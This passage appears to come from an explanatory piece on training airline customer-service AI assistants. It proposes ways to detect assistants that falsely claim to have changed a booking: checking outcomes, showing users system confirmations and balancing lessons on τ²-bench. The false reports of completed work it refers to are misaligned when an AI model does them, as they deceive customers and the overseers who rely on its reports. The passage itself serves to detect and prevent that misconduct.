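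Checking outcomes is the only remedy that doesn't depend on what the user knows. When the assistant claims to have moved a flight, a program can easily check the airline's records and reject the conversation if the booking hasn't changed. This would catch the false claims in the opening example. Checking that the assistant chose the right flight, charged the right card and followed the rules is harder, because someone has to specify the correct result for each request. τ²-bench supplies those results in advance, but a real company would probably have to pay staff to review a sample of conversations.

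A developer can also let the user see more of what was done. An airline could show the customer a confirmation taken directly from its booking system, with the new date, price and payment card, before asking whether the change was right. The customer's reaction would then be evidence about the booking itself, not just about the assistant's description of it. Lawrence and Riezler similarly turned database queries into short statements that people could check.

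Training can be unbalanced even when the checks are perfect, as happened with the airline-heavy lessons on τ²-bench. Kongsilp suggests choosing past lessons more evenly across skills, but hasn't tested whether that would prevent the losses.
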